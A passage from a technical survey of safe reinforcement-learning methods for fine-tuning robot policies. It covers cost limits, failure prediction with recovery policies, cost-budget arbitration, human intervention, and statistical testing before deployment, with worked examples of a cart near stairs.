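| HalfCheetah | 11,246 / 981 | 2,741 / 10 | 2,696 / 36 |
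| Hopper | 3,404 / 974 | 929 / 41 | 1,226 / 47 |
| Walker2d | 3,035 / 606 | 2,996 / 23 | 2,770 / 7 |

Both rules cut the cost greatly, and on Walker2d the return barely fell. But each rule left the average cost above the limit on four of the benchmark's ten tasks, so by that count the PID rule was no more reliable than the ordinary one. OmniSafe's PID rule lacks Marvel's adaptive weights, and the costs varied widely between evaluations.

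### Logs with few or no violations

If a careful operator's log contains no violations, a cost critic trained with ordinary targets predicts almost no cost anywhere, so the actor doesn't learn what to avoid. CPQ would raise the predicted cost of all unrecorded actions, without distinguishing the dangerous ones from the safe ones.

Such a log can also contain states from which a violation is already inevitable. If a supervisor stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle, the last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot would have crashed without help. Xue and colleagues' method for generating unsafe runs, PROCO, addresses this situation in five steps:

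1. A language model writes a cost function from a description of the danger, with instructions to mark nearby states as unsafe too.
2. PROCO checks this function on up to 100 real unsafe examples, all of which it has to flag, and on the safe log, where it may flag only a preset share. If it fails, the language model revises it.
3. An ensemble of networks learns from the log to predict the next state.
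4. Starting from recorded states, the current policy runs for a few simulated steps with added noise. PROCO keeps only the runs that contain a violation.
5. A critic learns the worst violation ahead, using the most pessimistic of the ensemble's predictions.

The extra margin in the first step shortens the simulation. At 20 steps a second, the earlier cart, which is 1 metre from the stairs and brakes too late, reaches them after about 12 steps. If the cost function also marks the last half metre before the stairs as unsafe, the simulated cart reaches a violation after 6 steps, so the prediction errors have less time to build up.

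Xue and colleagues' main guarantee, that PROCO recognises doomed states, rests on two assumptions. The first is that every doomed state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the robot does. This is reasonable for a rolling cart but less so for slow damage such as an overheating motor. The second is that the true next state always lies among the ensemble's predictions. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds, and derive a weaker guarantee for bounded prediction errors. If the log contains no violations, even the assumption that errors are small is doubtful, because the networks were trained on little data from near the danger. For example, they may all predict normal braking when the floor by the stairs is wet.

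The weaker guarantee also requires that similar state distributions have similar expected violations, which is true for any bounded measure of violation.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. A cost of 1 equals ten unsafe steps, and a policy counts as safe if its cost is at most 1.

| Algorithm | Average cost, without → with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17 | Average normalised reward |
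|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The gain in safety is large, but it reduced the reward by between half and almost three quarters. A "safe" policy may still take ten unsafe steps per episode, although the formal limit is zero. Longer simulated runs made the navigation tasks less safe, and so did replacing GPT o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro with DeepSeek R1 as the language model.

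Xue and colleagues made their test data by deleting the unsafe samples from datasets with many violations. This left many states close to danger, so the data were probably more informative than a careful operator's log.

PROCO's critic predicts the worst future violation instead of the total cost, so it cannot directly replace Q_cost in Lagrangian TD3. A team could train an ordinary cost critic on the generated transitions before fine-tuning, but Xue and colleagues did not test this.

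### What a limit on expected cost leaves unguarded

The algorithm changes λ only after it has measured the cost of complete episodes. If a robot uses up its whole cost allowance in the first 200 steps, λ stays the same for the rest of the episode unless the team adds a mechanism that accounts for the remaining allowance.

Rare, severe events are even harder to handle. Suppose a robot that otherwise causes no cost injures someone once in 1,000 episodes. The expected cost exceeds a limit of 20 only if the team assigns an injury a cost above 20,000. Even then, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 training episodes contain no injury, in which case λ never rises and the cost critic has no example to learn from. If an injury occurs and the update uses only that episode, a rate of 0.01 raises λ by about 200. In the speed example, the robot would then practically stop, and λ would need about 1,000 updates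 without violations to fall back.

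## Backup policies, action checks and tests before deployment

Safeguards outside the learner's objective can act earlier than a Lagrange multiplier, which rises only after a harmful episode has ended. An action check inspects each action before the motors execute it and can replace the action or hand control to a backup policy or a person. A test before deployment determines whether an updated policy may run.

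The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as a cap on speed near people. It works even if the critic is completely wrong, but only for dangers that someone can define from what the robot senses at that moment. Detecting dangers that develop over several steps requires prediction.

### Predicting a failure and handing over control

*Failure-Aware RL* introduces FARL, a method for avoiding failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Before fine-tuning, it trains three components:

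- a task policy, from demonstrations of the task
- a recovery policy, from demonstrations of getting away from near-failures
- a world model, a network that predicts the next state and whether a failure occurs, from task demonstrations and recorded failures

During fine-tuning, the task policy proposes an action. The world model simulates that action and the task policy's next ones for H steps, and adds up the predicted failures:

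C_H = P(failure now) + γ_risk · P(failure in 1 step) + … + γ_risk^H · P(failure in H steps)

If C_H is at or below a threshold, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the recovery policy's action. PPO updates only the task policy, while the world model and recovery policy stay frozen. The recovery policy is frozen because failure data are scarce.

H must be long enough to cover the distance the robot needs to stop. The cart from earlier rolls at 2 m/s and needs 2 metres to brake. At 20 steps a second, a model with H = 10 first predicts the fall when the stairs are 1 metre away, which is too late. H = 20 is just enough. But with γ_risk = 0.9, a certain fall 20 steps away adds only 0.12 to the sum, so the threshold must be below 0.12.

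The simulated tests used 20 task demonstrations and 120 scripted recoveries per task. The failure data came from running the pretrained policy with added noise. Over a million steps of fine-tuning, FARL averaged 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than Uni-O4, the algorithm it builds on, which has no safeguards. The table gives the number of these episodes for FARL and two variants. One variant replaces the world model with a critic that estimates future risk directly, and the other replaces the recovery policy with a planner.

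| Task | FARL | Critic instead of world model | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both components helped most with the rolling ball. On the vase task, FARL's results varied by about 700 episodes, so its lead there may be due to chance. The remaining failures are also far too many for a real machine. With the fragile object, there was about one episode with a failure for every 295 steps.

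On a Franka robot arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average over three tasks, with 50 training episodes per task. The demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes of remote control per task, including deliberately steering the robot into failures. The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance, which its table of returns shows is FARL's average gain over its own starting point. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained 15.0%, though it started lower on all three tasks and finished lower on two.

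### What an override does to TD3's training data

FARL's PPO learner trains on recent transitions and then discards them. TD3 keeps overridden steps in its replay buffer and may train on them for the rest of the run, so it matters whether the buffer records the action the policy proposed or the one that replaced it.

Suppose the actor proposes rolling forward near the stairs, and the check makes the robot brake instead. Braking is worth 4 and rolling forward is worth −50, but the critic estimates that rolling forward is worth 12. One step earlier, the robot earned a reward of 1. The table shows what the critic learns if it fits its data exactly.

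| What the algorithm does | Value of braking | Value of rolling forward | Target one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the executed action | 4 | 12, uncorrected | 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88 |
| Stores the proposed action | Not updated | 4 | 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96 |
| Stores the executed action and applies the check in targets | 4 | 12, uncorrected | 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96 |

Storing the executed action keeps each transition accurate, but the new data never include the result of rolling forward, so the critic keeps overestimating that action's value and the actor keeps proposing it. The usual TD3 target also assumes that the robot will execute the actor's next action, so it overvalues the approach to the stairs, which can lead to more overrides.

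Storing the proposed action in the replay buffer treats the check as part of the environment. This is consistent as long as the check stays in place unchanged. However, the critic learns that rolling forward near stairs is harmless, so the robot can fall if someone removes the check.

Applying the check to the target action makes the critic learn the value of the policy and check together. This alone does not train the actor to stop proposing the dangerous action. To do that, a team can keep the behaviour-cloning penalty, which pulls the actor towards the executed braking action, or add an invented transition that gives the proposed action a low reward and ends the episode. With the invented transition, however, every false alarm trains the actor to avoid a safe action. FARL's experiments with PPO do not test any of these choices.

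### Tracking a cost budget during the episode

In *RBGA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose residual-budget guide arbitration, which tracks the remaining cost allowance at every step. It uses a frozen guide policy pretrained with IQL and an online policy trained from random weights with a Lagrangian version of SAC. In their main experiments, the cost limit d is 30, episodes last up to 75 steps, and costs are not discounted.

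1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a random number h. The guide may act only during the first h steps. The largest possible h falls from 75 to zero over the first 40,000 of 100,000 training iterations.
2. Before each action, the algorithm computes the remaining budget, b = d − cost so far.
3. Both policies propose an action. An estimator predicts the cost of taking each one and then following the online policy to the end of the episode. Call these predictions q_guide and q_online.
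4. The robot executes the guide's action if q_guide ≤ b and q_guide ≤ q_online + ζ, where the margin ζ is 1.
5. If the guide's action fails this test and q_online ≤ b, the robot executes the online action.
6. If both predictions exceed b, it executes the action with the lower one.

Here is an invented episode with h = 40.

| Step | Cost so far | Budget left | q_guide | q_online | Executed action |
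|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 22 | 26 | Guide's |
| 12 | 9 | 21 | 17 | 15 | Online, because the guide exceeds the margin |
| 25 | 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | Guide's, within both limits |
| 33 | 25 | 5 | 9 | 7 | Online, the lower of two that exceed the budget |
| 40 | 29 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Online, because the guide may no longer act |

At step 33, the expected total is 25 + 7 = 32, which exceeds the limit, and the algorithm has no way to prevent this. At step 40, the guide's action would add less to the total, but it is no longer a candidate. After the first 40,000 iterations, the budget has no effect on actions, and only the Lagrange multiplier restrains the online policy.

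Yu and colleagues prove two bounds on cost. When an action passes the budget test, the cost so far plus the true expected cost from then on is at most d + ε, where ε is the estimator's largest prediction error. This bound applies to steps 0, 12 and 25 of the example but not to steps 33 and 40.

The other bound covers the whole episode. A guide action can cost at most ζ + 2ε more than the online one, because each of the two predictions may be wrong by ε. If the largest possible h is H_max, the guide can act on H_max/2 steps on average. With undiscounted costs, this gives

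expected excess over d ≤ online policy's own excess + (ζ + 2ε) · H_max/2

At the start of training, H_max is 75, so the bound allows an extra cost of 37.5 even with a perfect estimator, which is more than the limit. An estimator error of 2 raises this to 187.5. The bound is also relative to an online policy that may be unsafe, and it assumes that this policy stays fixed throughout the episode, whereas a full episode in the experiments spanned about nine rounds of ten updates. Yu and colleagues extend the bound to this case by adding a term for updates that raise the expected cost, but their assumptions don't limit that term.

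The estimator averages two networks' predictions. Using the higher one, as the SAC learner does with its cost critics, would be more cautious.

Yu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four tasks in which two robot hands pass or throw an object while keeping their finger joints within limits. With three seeds per task, the episode cost stayed close to its limit, and rewards and success rates were higher than with six alternatives. Without the budget test, agents took longer to satisfy the cost limit and earned no more reward. The closest evidence for TD3 comes from a Lagrangian version of its predecessor, DDPG. The method also kept costs near the limit there, although reward dropped temporarily on one task.

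The method is far from ready for training on a real robot. The budget test starts only after 2,000 iterations of training the estimator. By then the simulated robots have taken about 1.3 million steps, or 18 hours at 20 steps a second. Yu and colleagues ran a policy on a physical arm and hand only after they had finished training it in simulation.

### When the backup policy is outside its data

A backup policy can fail when fine-tuning takes the robot into conditions the backup wasn't trained for. For example, a recovery policy that learned to brake at 1 m/s may brake too late or tip the robot over if fine-tuning teaches the task policy to drive at 2 m/s. FARL's theoretical analysis excludes this problem by assuming that the recovery policy gives a safe action with high probability in every state.

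*Guided Online Distillation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that a useful guide can be a poor backup. The guide is a decision transformer, a large network that predicts actions from recent states, actions and the return still to be earned. It controls the beginning of each training episode, and a small network learns to do the rest. On all eight simulated navigation tasks, the guide had a higher average cost than either of two policies trained from scratch. On the task in which a car must reach a goal, the costs were 49.9 for the guide, 20.4 and 24.3 for the policies trained from scratch, and 10.8 for the small network. The guide led the small network to rewarding parts of the task, but returning control to the guide in an emergency would have made the car less safe.

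In simulated driving based on real traffic recordings, the small network reached its destination in 73% of test scenes, compared with 54% for the guide. The small network's cost was 1.15, slightly below the guide's 1.25 but above the 1.05 of one policy trained from scratch. Recorded traffic contains few collisions, so the guide had few examples of them to learn from.

Li, Liu and colleagues also argue that mixing the guide's transitions with the learner's in one replay buffer makes an ordinary critic inaccurate for the learner's behaviour. They therefore train the small network with IQL. The IQL version earned more reward on all nine tasks than a version trained with CVPO, a constrained actor-critic method, but other differences between the two algorithms could explain the gap. TD3's targets are valid for transitions from any policy, so the risk for TD3 is poor coverage. If the guide always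 handles the approach to a doorway, the buffer contains little about what the learner would do there.

### When the predictor is wrong

FARL's world model was trained on failures the pretrained policy made under added noise, which resemble the failures to expect early in fine-tuning. After many updates, the task policy may fail in a new way, and a world model with no training data on that failure can predict a normal outcome and let the action through. The world model stays frozen, so it isn't trained on the new failures.

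A team could treat unfamiliar states as a warning, for example by training several world models and handing control to the backup policy whenever their predictions disagree. But the backup policy then takes over in the states its own data are least likely to cover. False alarms also reduce the data TD3 collects on its own actions. If the check wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, the backup interrupts a 1,000-step episode about ten times.

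### When no safe action remains

Once the cart is 1 metre from the stairs, every action leads to a fall. FARL still hands control to the recovery policy, and the budget method takes the action with the lower predicted cost. Neither method trains a policy specifically to limit the damage when a fall is unavoidable.

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) does this during offline pretraining. It estimates the probability that the policy will violate the constraint at any later step, and divides states into feasible and infeasible. In feasible states, the policy maximises reward while keeping predicted future cost at zero. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and minimises cost. For the cart, this would mean braking all the way to the edge and arriving at 1.4 m/s instead of 2 m/s, with half the energy.

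For fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues freeze the pretrained policy, add a new one that learns online, and choose randomly between their proposed actions, with probabilities based on the pretrained critic's values. In the standard form of this rule, an action rated one point lower than the alternative still has a 27% chance of being chosen, so the rule favors higher-rated actions but does not block dangerous ones. Cao and colleagues report almost no safety violations on simulated tasks that use camera images, and they report that a Franka robot arm adapted to new unsafe regions after a few trials. Their method depends on a learned world model and does not use TD3.

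### Human intervention

A human supervisor can recognise dangers that nobody included in the cost function, but reacts slowly. If the supervisor takes one second to notice the stairs and press stop, the cart rolls another 2 metres before it starts to brake, so the supervisor has to start reacting while the cart is still 4 metres away. The supervisor has to stay this attentive for almost three hours during a fine-tuning run of 200,000 steps. Supervision is more reliable for dangers that develop slowly, such as an overheating motor, and for inspecting the robot between episodes.

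Stopping is not always safe. A two-legged robot falls if its motors switch off, and an arm may drop what it is holding. The team has to design and test the stopping behaviour like any other backup policy.

Human corrections affect TD3's data the same way automatic overrides do. The supervisor prevents the accident, so the buffer never records the outcome of the action that would have caused it.

### Returning to the last tested policy

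The HiP3 paper suggested keeping the offline policy as a fallback. A team can also fall back on any earlier policy that passed its tests. The trigger for switching to the fallback should include safety cost as well as return, because the two can rise together.

Switching back to the old policy is safer between episodes than halfway through one. Partway through an episode, the new policy may have brought the robot to a speed or posture that the old policy never encountered, and the old policy's test results wouldn't apply there. Those results also don't apply if a motor has worn since the test.

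Restoring only the actor may not help for long, because the critics that pushed it towards bad actions will do so again when training resumes. The team can keep the restored actor frozen while the critics train on the transitions from the failure. Deleting these transitions along with the failed policy would discard the evidence needed to correct the critics.

### How many test episodes are enough

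If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, it passes n independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The times below assume episodes of 1,000 steps at 20 steps a second.

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
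| 100 | 3% | 1.4 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 4.2 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 42 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 17 days |

Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, a robot that runs 200 episodes a day fails once every five days on average. One failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need around 4,700 episodes to show the same rate. The team has to choose the number of episodes and the number of failures allowed in advance, because the bound is invalid if it keeps testing until the result looks good. The episodes must also resemble the conditions of real use, since 3,000 runs on a dry floor are weak evidence of how the robot will perform on a wet one.

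Results from testing a policy with its action check apply only to that combination. The test may also provide little evidence about the backup. If the backup takes over in 30 of the 3,000 episodes and never fails, the upper bound on its own failure rate is still about 10%.

The larger problem for fine-tuning is that each actor update produces an untested policy. TD3 updates the actor 100,000 times in 200,000 steps, and testing each version for 3,000 episodes would take about 475 years.

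### Updating in tested batches

The practical alternative is to change the deployed policy rarely and test every change. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a statistical procedure for such tests. The user chooses a minimum average return and an error probability δ, and the procedure returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ.

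1. The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to find one candidate policy that it expects to pass the test.
3. It uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's average return, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays.

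Keeping the sets separate matters because a search over many policies will find some that look good on the data by chance. Testing even two candidates on the same data can double the error probability.

The procedure can evaluate a candidate policy without running it. It weights each recorded return by how much more or less likely the candidate was to choose the recorded actions than the policy that collected the data. On Mountain Car, a simple simulated driving problem, the version without further assumptions found an improvement with 900 episodes, while approximate versions needed as few as 50. In repeated use, the procedure wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the 5% limit set by δ.

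These weights don't suit TD3, because its deterministic actor has no action probabilities. Adding the usual exploration noise to both policies supplies probabilities, but the weights then vary too much to be useful. If the candidate changes each of the cheetah's six torques by only 0.01, the average weight over 1,000 steps is 1, but the average squared weight is about 10²⁶. Almost all weights are close to zero, and no realistic number of episodes gives a useful bound. A TD3 team therefore has to run the candidate in a simulator or a fenced area. It also needs to test cost or failures separately, because Thomas and colleagues define safety by average return alone.

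The risk of accepting a bad policy grows with repeated updates. Thomas and colleagues also describe a loop in which the best accepted policy collects a batch of episodes, the algorithm tests a new candidate, and the process repeats. They originally stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total risk to at most 5% over 20 rounds, each test needs δ = 0.0025, which raises the number of episodes needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% from 3,000 to about 6,000 per round.

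Testing in batches also removes part of what makes online fine-tuning effective, because the accepted policy collects the data while TD3 trains a candidate that doesn't act. The candidate therefore never takes the actions whose values its critics overestimate. The DDPG agent that learned without acting in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment had the same disadvantage. Small batches and a behaviour-cloning penalty would keep the candidate closer to its data, but small batches also require more rounds of testing.
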